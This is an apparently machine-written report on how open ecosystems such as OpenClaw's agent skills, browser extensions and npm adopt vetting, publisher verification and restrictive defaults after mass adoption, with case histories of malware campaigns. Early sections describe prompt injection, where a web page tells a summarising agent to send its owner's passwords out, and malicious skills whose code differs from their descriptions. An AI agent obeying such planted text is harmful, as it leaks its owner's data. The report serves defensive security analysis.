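# How quickly open ecosystems of autonomous agents harden after viral adoption

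## What it means for an open ecosystem to harden

An open ecosystem is a platform for which outsiders can publish add-ons or devices without prior permission. Browser extensions, npm's JavaScript packages, and many internet-connected cameras and routers reached users this way. Mobile apps did too, with the major exception of Apple's, which the company has reviewed since its store opened. Hardening means adopting rules, defaults and checks that make abuse harder or less damaging, such as a scan for malicious code or a login that needs more than a password.

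Growth has usually come before hardening. In his book on open technology, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain described how an open system starts in a backwater, takes contributions from all sides, unexpectedly attracts a mainstream public, and then runs into serious trouble "precisely because of that success" (Zittrain (2008), in *Part II*). He also warned that people who lose patience with the trouble may close the system or leave it for a closed one.

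The newest case is OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model operate its owner's computer. It gained 60,000 stars (bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub) in the four days after 29 January 2026, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*. Anyone could publish add-ons for it. In its first audit, the company Koi Security checked 2,857 of them and identified 341, about 12%, as malicious. When an agent framework gains a mass following within weeks, how long does it then take until every new add-on has to pass a check before anyone can install it?

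### Agents and their add-ons

The older terms come from ordinary programming. A package is a bundle of reusable code; a programmer who needs to convert dates between time zones can install a date package instead of writing one. Users install packages from a central registry, which *Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024) defines as the service that stores and indexes packages so that users can download them. It gives npm as its example of a registry that accepts packages its users have already built.

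An agent framework is software that lets a language model carry out tasks with tools, files and accounts. In the earliest version of OpenClaw, the owner sent a WhatsApp message from a phone, and a program on the owner's Mac carried out the request by running commands and moving files. Li and colleagues use "autonomous agent" only for systems that remember earlier interactions, plan in several steps, call outside tools and act without a person approving each step.

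A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a task. The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and released it as an open standard that December. One example, from Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills*, is a skill that holds the company's brand colours and typography. The agent at first sees only the skill's name and description, roughly 50 tokens (word fragments). If the task calls for it, the agent reads the main file of about 500 tokens, and it can run any script in the folder. A skill can therefore do harm through its text or its code. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent chooses a skill by its description, while the scripts act on the machine, and nothing forces the two to agree.

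ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw's skills and plugins. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. For example, the social media service listed on ClawHub as *RADAAR* gives an agent 94 tools through its MCP server, including tools to schedule posts and send messages from the user's inbox.

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. For example, an agent asked to summarise a web page may find a line telling it to send its owner's saved passwords to some address. A person would find the line odd, but the agent may act on it. Li and colleagues list the three conditions that make this dangerous: the agent can reach private data, it reads content from strangers, and it can send things out. When all three hold, whoever wrote the page can in effect act with the owner's authority.

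A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how the small company Workloft, before trying a scanner that others had written, put it in a sandbox with no passwords, keys or network connection. If the scanner had been malicious, it could not have sent data anywhere.

### Six steps and a starting date

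Each interval starts in the month when mass adoption began, which for OpenClaw is January 2026. Peter Steinberger had released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, but it drew only modest attention for two months. Attackers have little to gain from a program with few users, and its maintainers have little reason to build defences. Counting from the release would add two months to every interval, which is negligible for an ecosystem as old as npm but substantial for one with about a year of history. Rounding to months also distorts short intervals. Because the surge began on 29 January, a measure adopted in mid-February counts as one month although barely two weeks had passed. GitHub stars are also an imperfect measure of adoption because they record interest rather than installations.

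Six steps run from that date.

| Step | What counts | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| First mass abuse | A documented case in which many malicious items, or many hijacked devices, affected ordinary users | A researcher's demonstration; a single bad item |
| Post-publication scanning | Automatic checks that run after an item can already be installed | A one-off audit by an outside company |
| Publisher verification | Proof of who controls a publishing account, by identity check or strong login | A confirmed email address; a minimum account age |
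| Mandatory vetting | A check, automatic or human, that every new item must pass before anyone can install it | A badge for selected items; review after a complaint |
| Restrictive defaults | Permission limits or a sandbox that apply unless the user removes them | A sandbox that users may switch on |
| Legal duties | Binding obligations on platforms, publishers or makers, from the day they apply | A bill, official guidance or a voluntary code |

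The list includes first mass abuse, although it is an event and not a protective measure, because its timing helps distinguish precautions from reactions. Two registries may start vetting items equally long after viral adoption but for quite different reasons, if one starts a month before its first abuse campaign and the other a month after.

The order is not fixed, and an ecosystem need not take every step. Cable and Steindler's scale of maturity for package registries runs from level 0 to level 3. Level 1 requires support for strong login. Level 2 adds scanning for known malware and makes strong login compulsory for the most critical packages. Level 3 extends that login rule to all maintainers and adds support for provenance, a verifiable record of who built an item and from what source. No level requires every package to pass a check before release, so a registry could reach the top of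 the scale without adopting the kind of mandatory vetting that app stores use.

An ecosystem that has not yet hardened is a censored case, so only its minimum waiting time is known. Leaving out censored cases would make hardening look faster than it is, because the average would include only ecosystems that had hardened.

Dates for legal duties also need a jurisdiction, because a single worldwide date for "platform liability" would be wrong almost everywhere. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, describe how a US federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that Amazon was not a traditional seller and so was not strictly liable for outside vendors' products. Two years later, a California court held Amazon strictly liable for a defective hoverboard that an overseas vendor had shipped directly to the customer.

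### Checks on paper and checks in force

Mandatory vetting can be done by software or by people, and the two differ greatly in how much work they take and what they catch. Alfred and Bob ran an automatic scanner over 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, and it raised 276 findings of high or critical severity. They read all 276 and found that none was malicious, seven accurately described something risky, and 269 were false alarms. Some of the false alarms came from skills that quote a typical injection phrase in order to tell the agent to ignore it. When used to block uploads, the same scanner stopped nine of ten malicious skills that they had planted. The trial was small and they made the attacks themselves, but the difficulty is general. A registry that let such a scanner reject uploads without human review would turn away a lot of honest work, and loosening the scanner's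 settings would let more malicious uploads through. Human reviewers can tell the two apart, but they are slow. The date when vetting becomes mandatory therefore means little unless we also know whether people or software do it.

Whether ClawHub counts as hardened depends on how hardening is defined. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* documentation describes the registry as open by default, meaning anyone with a GitHub account older than a set minimum can upload. The age limit slows down someone who creates accounts in bulk, but it isn't publisher verification because it doesn't establish who is behind an account. Guo and colleagues classed the checks the registry used in March 2026 as post-publication scanning. One component compared files with known malware, and another used a language model to read the code. Neither could establish whether a skill's description matched its behaviour, or what several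 harmless-looking skills might do in combination.

The labels on a listing should be read with the same care. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page includes "Pending" among the possible results, for audits that have not finished, and cautions that even a "Pass" is no guarantee. One of OpenClaw's scanners, from the Chinese company Tencent, supplies evidence but cannot block installation by itself. OpenClaw also lists states such as "held", in which a release is not fully available to install. Scanning amounts to vetting only if users cannot install an item while its audit is pending, and the word "scanned" does not show whether they can.

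Older software offers many examples of protections that did not work. Microsoft supplied access controls with Windows NT, but Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), called them often irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator powers anyway. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, vendors chose and paid their evaluators, so they had an incentive to pick lenient ones. A careless evaluator could in theory lose its licence, but Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme satisfactory in none. The date that matters for each step is therefore when its rule began to bind all new items, not when it was announced.

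### Why protection tends to come late

Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that insecurity is at least as much a matter of incentives as of technique. He pointed to three features of information markets. A product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, the first copy is expensive to produce but further copies cost almost nothing, and switching products is expensive for customers. Together these features favour a single dominant firm, so a company gains more from releasing its product early than from making it secure. He wrote that "We'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was perfectly rational behaviour in many such markets.

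His next point bears most directly on add-ons. A platform wins more by attracting developers than by attracting users, since users follow the software. Compulsory security makes developers' work harder, so a platform that imposes it early becomes less attractive to the group it most needs. Vetting every skill before release has this effect because it makes authors wait, and a rival registry may not.

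Anderson also argued that security depends on who pays when it fails. He compared fraud at cash machines across countries. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible, and the banks grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. Anderson also cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that a person might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computer but not $1 to stop it being used to attack Amazon. Buyers do little to correct these problems because they cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one, and so will not pay extra for security.

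Hua and Spier's formal model makes the incentive exact. A platform connects users with firms, of which a share λ is harmful. It collects a price *p* for each interaction and spends effort *e* on auditing, which catches a harmful firm with probability *e* at a cost *c(e)*. Harmful firms injure a user with probability θ_b and safe ones with probability θ_g, and for each injury a court makes the platform pay *w_p*. Its profit is then

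$$\Pi(e) = (1-e)\lambda(p-\theta_b w_p) + (1-\lambda)(p-\theta_g w_p) - c(e)$$

With the price held fixed, more auditing increases the platform's profit only while its marginal cost *c′(e)* is below λ(θ_b *w_p* − *p*). If the platform has no liability, that expression becomes −λ*p* because the platform loses a fee for each harmful firm it catches, so its most profitable amount of auditing is none. The socially optimal amount is positive whenever the expected harm exceeds the harmful firm's gain.

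That version assumes that users cannot decline the interaction. People who install skills can, and Hua and Spier find that this changes the result, because users who fear harm will pay less and the platform loses revenue. If users also observe the auditing effort and bear all the harm themselves, liability is unnecessary and may even do damage. Neither condition fits agent add-ons well. Users see a listing's label but little of the auditing behind it, and a stolen password may open an employer's systems as well as their own. A free registry collects no fee, but a growing catalogue can tempt its owner in much the same way as fees would.

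The platform owner's reputation, by contrast, gives it a reason to harden early. In October 2007 Steve Jobs announced that outside developers would have to wait until the following February for the tools to write iPhone apps. In the letter, reprinted in *Fortune* (Elmer-DeWitt, *Steve Jobs*, 2007), he wrote that Apple was trying to open the phone to developers while protecting its users from malware, and that the iPhone would be "a highly visible target". Apple sold the phone under its own name and would have taken the blame for an infected one, and it accepted a delay of months before any mass abuse of its apps had occurred. Apple may also have had a commercial motive. Elmer-DeWitt noted that a recent Apple update had wiped out the unofficial apps already on people's phones, and *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Tyler Moore, 2006) had argued that platform owners ignore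 security while they build their position and later add too much of it, to lock customers in. But even a firm that wants control for commercial reasons will still vet early.

Concern for reputation more often leads firms to improve security after the damage is done. *Economics of Malware* (van Eeten and Bauer, 2008) drew on 41 interviews with software vendors, internet providers, banks and others, and found that every type of firm felt some of the harm it caused, though often too weakly to change course quickly. Their clearest case is Microsoft, which all but stopped work on its next operating system after the worm and virus outbreaks of 2002 and 2003 and moved developers to the security of Windows XP. The resulting 2004 update turned on the firewall and automatic updates by default. The outbreaks had not hit Microsoft directly, so van Eeten and Bauer considered reputation the most plausible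 explanation. By then Windows already dominated its market, and the company could risk annoying developers.

Even an owner who bears the financial losses from abuse may choose to wait. Many banks in the same study said they compensated customers for online fraud, yet they preferred to keep losses at a tolerable level because stricter security might have slowed the growth of online banking, which was worth more to them. If that reasoning carries over to agent frameworks, an owner with a strong brand will introduce vetting early only if it expects to lose more from abuse than from slower growth. If the owner is a volunteer project with no product to sell, the first mass abuse is likely to come well before mandatory vetting.

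## Browser extensions in Firefox and Chrome

A browser extension is a small program that adds a function to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or checking grammar. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, was at first stricter with extensions than Google. Its reviewers, many of them volunteers, read each extension before listing it, while Google opened Chrome's catalogue in 2009 with almost no human review. This contradicts the idea that companies with a brand to protect vet early and volunteer projects vet late.

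### Opposite starting points

For Firefox's first ten years, Mozilla vetted extensions carefully, but only those in its official catalogue, addons.mozilla.org. Developers could also distribute extensions from their own sites, as Mozilla's *Introducing Extension Signing* (2015) acknowledged, so they could avoid review by staying out of the catalogue.

Google began accepting extension uploads on 23 November 2009. *Extensions* (Zheng, 2009) described the review of most uploads as "fully automated". People reviewed only extensions that contained NPAPI components (native code with full access to the computer) or worked on files stored on the user's disk. Two weeks later, Google opened the gallery to users of Chrome's beta version with a little over 300 extensions (Chromium Blog, *Extensions beta launched, with over 300 extensions!*, 2009). *A Year of Extensions* (Chromium Blog, 2010) reported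 that after a year the gallery held more than 8,500 extensions and a third of Chrome users had installed at least one. December 2009 is therefore a reasonable date from which to measure how quickly Chrome's extension system hardened, although its growth was far steadier than OpenClaw's.

Whether Chrome had mandatory vetting from that first day depends on what the automatic check looked for. In *Approval of extensions*, Arpit (2011), a Chrome user, asked Google to approve extensions manually, as Mozilla and Opera did, and cited incidents involving two extensions. Mihai Parparita of the Chrome team replied that limited interfaces, fine-grained permissions and user reports struck the right balance, and that posting to the store should not become "a bottleneck and time-drain for developers". His reply illustrates Anderson's point about courting developers. Parparita did not list the automatic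 check among the safeguards, which suggests that it did little to stop malicious extensions. By October 2018 Google was announcing "additional" review for extensions with powerful permissions, so some basic review of the rest must have existed by then. *It's not Easy* (2025), a study of machine-learning detectors for malicious extensions, describes a vetting process that every new upload must now pass. Chrome's mandatory vetting thus began between 2011 and 2018, and no single announcement marks it.

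### Closing the routes around the catalogue

Many Windows programs came with a companion extension, and Chrome was supposed to ask users whether they wanted it. Malicious programs bypassed this prompt and silently installed extensions that, for example, replaced the new tab page. The Chromium Blog's *Protecting Windows users from malicious extensions* (2013) called this a leading cause of complaints from Windows users, so mass abuse of Chrome extensions began by November 2013 at the latest.

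Google responded by limiting where extensions could come from. From 27 May 2014, Chrome on Windows installed only extensions hosted in the Chrome Web Store, and it could disable those installed from elsewhere (Kay, 2014, *Protecting Chrome users from malicious extensions*). A year later, *Continuing to protect Chrome users from malicious extensions* (Leichtling, 2015) reported that requests for help with removing unwanted extensions had fallen by 75%. This is a large fall, but requests for help are an imperfect measure of infections because an extension that spies quietly will prompt few of them. Google had exempted the developer channel, a pre-release version of Chrome for programmers, and attackers then began using malicious software to move ordinary users onto it. Google ended that exemption on Windows in May 2015 and announced the same rule for Macs from July.

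Mozilla wanted developers to still be able to distribute extensions themselves, so it made signing compulsory instead. To sign an extension, Mozilla computes a short fingerprint of its files and uses a private key that only Mozilla holds to create a signature from the fingerprint. When a user tries to install the extension, Firefox checks the signature with the matching public key and computes the fingerprint again. It refuses the installation if the fingerprints differ or the signature is missing. A valid signature shows that Mozilla signed exactly these files, but not that they are harmless.

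Developers whose add-ons were outside the catalogue now had to upload each release to Mozilla for signing, though they did not have to list it there. Mozilla automatically signed add-ons already in the catalogue, in batches. Mozilla's *The Case for Extension Signing* (2015) recorded developers' objections to the extra work and to one organisation's control over all add-ons. Mozilla had planned to enforce the rule in the summer of 2015, but Firefox did not begin refusing unsigned extensions until version 43 that December. Users could switch the check off until August 2016, when Firefox 48 removed the switch from the ordinary release. The versions for developers and the long-term-support version still have the switch, according to Mozilla's *Signing and distributing your add-on*.

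Hardening can also be reversed. In September 2017 Mozilla began publishing most new add-ons after only automatic checks and moved human review to after publication. By then Firefox had blocked add-ons from bypassing its catalogue, but the catalogue no longer had the human review before publication that once set it apart.

### Permissions and Manifest V3

Every Chrome extension includes a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the extension requests. Some permissions let the extension use browser functions, such as reading cookies. Others, called host permissions, name the websites whose pages the extension may read and change. Chrome withholds functions that are not requested in the manifest and warns the user about powerful permissions before installation.

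A permission gives an extension an ability without limiting what the extension uses it for. Months before the launch, the Chromium Blog (2009) warned that an extension able to count the messages in a Gmail inbox could also read all the mail and post it on Twitter. Since Chrome 70, in 2018, users have been able to confine an extension to certain sites or make it wait for a click. Few people change such settings, and because the restriction is optional, it does not count as a restrictive default.

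Google announced most of its later hardening in one Chromium Blog post, *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by default*, on 1 October 2018. It banned obfuscated code, which is code deliberately made hard to read, because more than 70% of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions it blocked contained such code. The ban applied to new submissions the same day, but two other rules took much longer to take effect.

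Google promised that in 2019 it would start requiring Chrome extension publishers to use two-step login, which takes a code from a phone or a physical key as well as a password. In June 2021 it set a deadline of 2 August, but then said enforcement would take longer than expected, as Vumetric's *Google expects delays in enforcing 2FA for Chrome extension devs* (2021) reported. According to Google's *2-Step Verification* page, every developer account must now use two-step login before publishing or updating an extension.

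The other was Manifest V3, a new version of the rules for what extensions can contain and do. Its clearest security gain is the ban on remotely hosted code. Under Manifest V2, an extension could download code from its author's server after installation. A reviewer might approve a harmless package that fetched harmful code a week later, and the author could send that code only to some users. Manifest V3 requires all of an extension's code to be in the package its author submits to the store, though the extension may still fetch data, such as exchange rates. Agent skills that link to outside pages have the same weakness as Manifest V2 extensions, because the pages can change after the review.

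Google had planned to introduce Manifest V3 in 2019 and released it in late 2020. Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* shows how slowly the company phased out the old version. The Chrome Web Store stopped accepting new public V2 extensions in January 2022 and new private ones that June. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that almost 62% of extensions still used V2 eighteen months after the January cutoff, and noted that Google had extended its final deadline several times. Chrome began disabling installed V2 extensions in October 2024 and had disabled them for all ordinary users by 24 July 2025. The timeline lists 31 August 2026 as the date for removing the last ones from the store. The rule for new public extensions took effect 39 months after Google announced Manifest V3, and disabling the extensions people already used took another 42 months. Microsoft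 Edge, which runs the same kind of extension, started its consumer transition only in August 2026 and aimed to finish by the end of the year (Microsoft, 2026).

| Rule | Announced | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on Windows: installation only from the store | November 2013 | May 2014; all Windows channels from May 2015 |
| Firefox: compulsory signing | February 2015 | December 2015 with an opt-out; August 2016 without |
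| Chrome: no obfuscated code | October 2018 | Same day for new items; January 2019 for old ones |
| Chrome: two-step login for publishers | October 2018 | August 2021 or somewhat later |
| Chrome: Manifest V3 | October 2018 | January 2022 for new public items; July 2025 for installed ones |

### The objection from ad blockers

Manifest V3 also changed how extensions block advertisements, and the security case for that part is much weaker. Under V2, an ad blocker could pause and inspect each of a web page's requests before deciding whether to allow it. Under V3, the blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance and Chrome applies them. This is good for privacy because the blocker no longer needs to see its user's traffic, but it also can't make decisions that the rules don't cover. The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin* described the result as the end of that popular blocker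 in Chrome and a fundamental limit on the rest. Hsu and colleagues found that five of the ten most-used extensions in 2023 were content blockers, so these limits affect a great many people. Critics also doubt Google's motives because it earns most of its revenue from advertising.

Google replied in *Manifest V2 phase-out begins* that it had always meant to protect existing functions while improving security, privacy and performance. It did make concessions. According to Google's *What's new* page, Chrome raised the limit on active built-in rule lists per extension from 10 to 50, and the store later let some rule changes skip review so that blockers could update their lists faster.

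These concessions address the limits on rules but not the loss of case-by-case decisions. It isn't obvious that security required that loss. Under V3, an extension with the right permission can still watch requests but ordinarily can't hold them up, and spying requires only watching. Mozilla adopted V3 in Firefox and kept the older blocking method, so Google could have banned remote code without imposing the new limits on blockers.

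*Warning* (2026), published in April by Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), described 82 Chrome extensions that collected and sold personal data from more than 6.5 million users. Twelve were ad blockers with over 5.5 million users combined. Chrome had disabled V2 nine months earlier, so these extensions were presumably spying under V3. Google can still fairly cite them as evidence that trusting ad blockers with broad access is dangerous.

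### What two studies found

The best early figures come from Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues (2015), in *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*, who had access to Google's records. Their system, WebEval, examined each extension's code, its behavior during simulated browsing, and its developer's history. Human experts checked the results. Over three years they identified 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all extensions submitted to the store. They reported a detection rate of 96.5% for WebEval, but this excludes malicious extensions that nobody found.

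Google removed half of the malicious extensions within 25 minutes of their creation. Fewer than 100 escaped immediate detection, but they reached more than 50 million users. A store can therefore catch nearly all malicious uploads and still expose millions of users to the few it misses. The attackers made money mostly by redirecting web traffic and tracking users, and much less from spam or bank fraud.

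Hsu and colleagues, working outside Google, used ChromeStats, which has copied the Chrome Web Store's listings daily since July 2020, to collect 26,014 extensions with known problems up to May 2023. Google had removed 10,426 of these for malware and 15,404 for breaking its policies. The remaining 184 had vulnerabilities, which are unintentional flaws that an attacker could exploit. Extensions with malware had stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update, and the vulnerable versions for an average of 1,248 days. One malicious extension, TeleApp, lasted eight and a half years. About half of the extensions that researchers had found vulnerable in 2021 were still available and vulnerable two years later.

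The removal times of 25 minutes and 380 days differ because the two studies measured different populations. A service that checks once a day will miss most extensions that Google removes within half an hour, so Hsu and colleagues mainly saw those that had passed the first check. A few very old cases also raise the average. The malicious shares differ for a similar reason. In the later study, extensions removed for malware make up about 4% of all those collected, compared with 10% of submissions in the earlier one. The lower figure doesn't prove improvement, because it leaves out most of what Google stopped early. Koi Security's 12% for OpenClaw's skills is close to the 10% from Jagpal and colleagues, but Koi counted skills that people could already install, not submissions.

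Hsu and colleagues counted 346 million users of problem extensions, including 280 million users of malware, but these totals count someone with three such extensions three times. Ratings gave users little warning, since about half of the malicious extensions had none and the rest scored about as well as harmless ones. Google's reviewers were inconsistent. Of nine screenshot extensions with the same background code, Google removed three for policy violations, on dates weeks apart, although none of the three had changed in the meantime.

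Both studies are now dated, and the figures for 2026 come from separate investigations that cannot be combined into a rate. In February ThaiCERT's *Over 300 Chrome Extensions Found Secretly Harvesting User Data* (2026) reported data-stealing extensions with 37.4 million downloads in total. At least 153 of them began sending out browsing history and search queries immediately after installation. In April the security company Socket linked 108 malicious extensions to a single campaign with about 20,000 victims, and all 108 were still in the store when TechRepublic's *Massive Chrome Extension Scam Exposes 20,000 Users to Data Theft* (2026) appeared. Of the 82 data-selling extensions that ThaiCERT described in April, 75 were still available. Removed extensions can also return. heise online's *Fake AI Extensions for Chrome Endanger 260.000 Users* describes one that was removed from the store on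 6 February 2025 and returned two weeks later under a new identifier. Two-step login does not prevent this, because it proves only that someone controls an account, not who they are.

### Honest extensions that turn bad

Review is least effective against extensions that turn malicious after they pass. Google gave extensions automatic updates in 2009 so that developers could deliver bug fixes quickly, but attackers can use them to deliver malicious code just as quickly. An attacker who gains control of an extension that people already use can upload a new version, which browsers install without any action by the user. If the new version requires no powerful new permissions, the user sees no warning, and the listing keeps its good reviews and large user count.

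Attackers sometimes buy control of an established extension. The Great Suspender, which saved memory by putting idle tabs to sleep, had about two million users when its developer sold it in June 2020. A few months later the new owner released a version that could run code from an outside server, and Google disabled the extension as malware in February 2021. Hsu and colleagues found dormant malicious code in an apparently benign extension, G-Eye. Its code was identical to that of a malicious extension, but it lacked two permissions that the harmful part needed. A small edit to its manifest would have been enough to activate that part.

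An attacker can also steal a developer's account. In its 2018 post, Google gave this risk as its reason for requiring two-step login. On 24 December 2024 an employee of Cyberhaven, a data-protection company, received an email that claimed to come from Chrome Web Store support and threatened to remove the company's extension. A link in the email led to a real Google page that asked the employee to authorise an application, and that authorisation let the attacker publish new versions. The employee had two-step login, but the attacker never had to pass it. The altered extension passed Google's review, was published on Christmas Day and stayed in the store for about a day. It had around 400,000 users, and the added code looked for access to their Facebook advertising accounts.

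Signing did not help because, as Google's *Verified uploads in the Chrome Web Store* explains, Google holds the signing key and signs new packages automatically, so anyone who can get into the developer's dashboard can publish. Since 7 May 2025 developers have been able to register their own key, after which the store rejects any upload not signed with it. Had such a key been registered, Cyberhaven's attacker would have had to steal it as well. But registration is optional, and it gives no protection when the key holder is the attacker.

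ShadyPanda, a group Koi Security named in December 2025, seems to have run the largest campaign by a single group reported in 2025 or 2026. According to BGR's *Cyberhackers Just Turned 150 Browser Extensions Into Viruses*, it ran several legitimate extensions for years before turning them into spyware, in a seven-year operation that infected about 4.3 million Chrome and Edge browsers. TweakTown's *'Long con' browser extensions infect 2.3M Chrome and Edge users* describes another campaign that used the same method. A check of the first upload would have found little in either case, since the early versions did what they promised.

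Stores could review every update as strictly as a first submission, but urgent fixes would then wait in the same queue. Google has loosened review in places, for example by letting developers return to the previous published version without a new review, which helps after a bad release. It has also added duties for developers. From 1 August 2026, an extension may collect only the data that its stated purpose strictly requires, and developers must tell users if they change how they handle data after installation (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). Someone who buys an extension to spy on its users will not comply with these rules.

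## The npm package registry

npm is the registry from which JavaScript programmers install packages, and also the name of the program that installs them. Isaac Schlueter released it in 2010. Its rules were looser than those of either browser's catalogue: for sixteen years anyone with an npm account could publish a package that others could install at once. By April 2026 programmers were publishing more than 30,000 packages a day, according to GitHub, the Microsoft-owned company that runs the registry.

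npm grew over years, with no sudden surge like OpenClaw's. Counting from its release in 2010 therefore gives the longest possible interval for each step.

### Dependencies and install scripts

Most packages rely on other packages, called dependencies, and npm installs these along with their own dependencies. If fifty packages use a small helper, and fifty others use each of those, a change to the helper can reach about 2,500 packages whose authors may never have heard of it. Authors usually accept any version within a range, so a fresh installation often picks up the newest release without anyone choosing it. Anyone who can publish the helper can therefore deliver code to the users of all those packages, much as the buyer of a browser extension can deliver code to its users.

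A package can also contain install scripts, which npm runs during installation. These have legitimate uses, such as compiling code and setting file permissions (Rojas, 2026, *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8*). But until July 2026, npm ran them without asking and with the programmer's own access to files and keys. A malicious package could therefore steal a programmer's passwords even if they installed it and never used it.

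### Early warnings

In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu, angry about a dispute over a package name, withdrew all his packages from npm. One of them, left-pad, was eleven lines long and added spaces to the start of a piece of text. Builds failed around the world until npm restored it about two hours later. The episode showed that, even without an attack, a great deal of software could be disrupted by its dependence on one person's trivial package. npm then restricted authors' ability to withdraw packages.

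In July 2018 an attacker got into the account of an eslint-scope maintainer who had reused a password and had not turned on two-factor login. The attacker published a version of the package with an install script that stole npm credentials from anyone who installed it. In response, npm cancelled every login token issued before that day. The 2025 worm used the same method and added automatic republishing.

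Later in 2018, event-stream's author, who had lost interest in the package, handed it to a volunteer. The volunteer added a dependency containing code to steal bitcoin from users of one particular wallet. Stronger login security would not have prevented this, because the volunteer was entitled to publish.

Neither case meets the definition of mass abuse, since each involved only one or two poisoned packages. Shai-Hulud, in September 2025, clearly meets it, though smaller campaigns came first.

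### Accounts before packages

GitHub bought npm in April 2020. The previous owner, npm, Inc., had already put much of its security work into protecting accounts, and GitHub kept that priority. GitHub (2021) explained that attackers more often uploaded malware through their own accounts, but that the rarer takeover of a popular maintainer's account could reach far more people. Hijackers had recently taken over the packages ua-parser-js, coa and rc. By November 2021 at the latest, more than eleven years after npm's release, GitHub was automatically scanning new versions after publication, and it had responded to some takeovers of popular packages within ten minutes.

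In the same post, GitHub disclosed a flaw that could have let attackers publish a new version of any npm package. One service checked the user's permission against the package named in the request, while another took the name from the uploaded file, and nothing forced the two names to match. GitHub fixed the flaw within six hours of the report. Its logs showed no exploitation, but they went back only to September 2020, after the flaw was introduced.

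GitHub made two-factor login compulsory in stages during 2022. In February the rule covered maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents (other packages that rely on them), in May the top 500, and in November maintainers of packages with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents. This left a large gap, because much publishing is automatic. A build service, which tests and packages software on rented computers, cannot enter a code from somebody's phone. It logs in with a token, a long string used in place of a password. Some tokens skipped the second factor, so a thief who had one needed neither the password nor the phone.

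In 2023 GitHub added provenance to npm. The build service signs a record of the source repository and the workflow (the file of build instructions) that produced a package. On 31 July 2025 GitHub introduced trusted publishing, which removes the need for a long-lived token (GitHub, 2025). The maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, the build service issues a signed statement identifying it. npm checks the statement against the maintainer's setting and returns a credential that expires within minutes. Python's registry had offered trusted publishing since April 2023, 27 months earlier.

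### Shai-Hulud

In early September 2025, attackers tricked the maintainer Josh Junon into giving up his npm login and put malware into 18 packages. Decipher (2025) estimated that the attackers' wallets held a couple of hundred dollars in cryptocurrency. Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that copies itself from one victim to the next), appeared a week later.

The attackers first used stolen credentials to publish a new release of a trusted package with an added install script. When a programmer installed that release, the script searched the machine for secrets, including npm tokens and keys to other services. It used TruffleHog, an ordinary tool for finding leaked passwords, and tested which secrets still worked. It then copied them to a public GitHub repository named Shai-Hulud. If the script found an npm token, it added itself to the other packages it could publish with that token. Each new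 release could then repeat the process on another machine, with little manual work by the attackers.

GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that the company removed "500+ compromised packages" and blocked uploads containing the worm's known traces. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counts 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions, so GitHub's figure almost certainly refers to versions.

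A second wave followed on 24 November. Semgrep's *Sha1-Hulud* (2025) reported more than 525 affected packages so far, and Xygeni reported more than 830 within hours. This version could also erase a victim's home directory.

### What GitHub promised and what it enforced

GitHub said in its September plan that it would soon allow only three ways of publishing: by hand with two-factor login, with tokens that lasted seven days, or through trusted publishing. Within weeks, GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) softened the token rule, making seven days the default lifetime and 90 days the maximum.

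GitHub also promised to end classic tokens, an old type that gave broad access to an account and did not have to expire. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) said they would be revoked on 19 November. GitHub postponed this until programmers had a command-line tool for managing the replacements, and revoked the classic tokens on 9 December, as GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) confirmed. The worm's second wave struck during the three-week delay. Revoking the tokens on time might have slowed it, but the worm also stole other kinds of credentials.

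| Measure | Plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day publishing tokens | September 2025 | Softened: seven days by default, up to 90 allowed |
| End of classic tokens | Mid-November 2025 | Done on 9 December 2025 |
| Two-factor login for publishing new packages | December 2025 | On by default; older packages kept their settings |
| Human approval of each release | Announced December 2025 | Available since May 2026, but optional |
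| Install scripts off by default | Announced June 2026 | Done in July 2026, in npm version 12 |
| No direct publishing with tokens that skip two-factor login | Around January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Malware scan before release | Announced July 2026 | In force by early September 2026 |

The tokens that skip two-factor login are the largest remaining exception. GitHub kept them in November 2025 so that build services could continue publishing. Since 31 July 2026, holders can no longer use these tokens to add maintainers or create more tokens, but they can still publish with them (GitHub, *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). npm has therefore not finished verifying its publishers by the strict test, which requires a rule that binds every new item.

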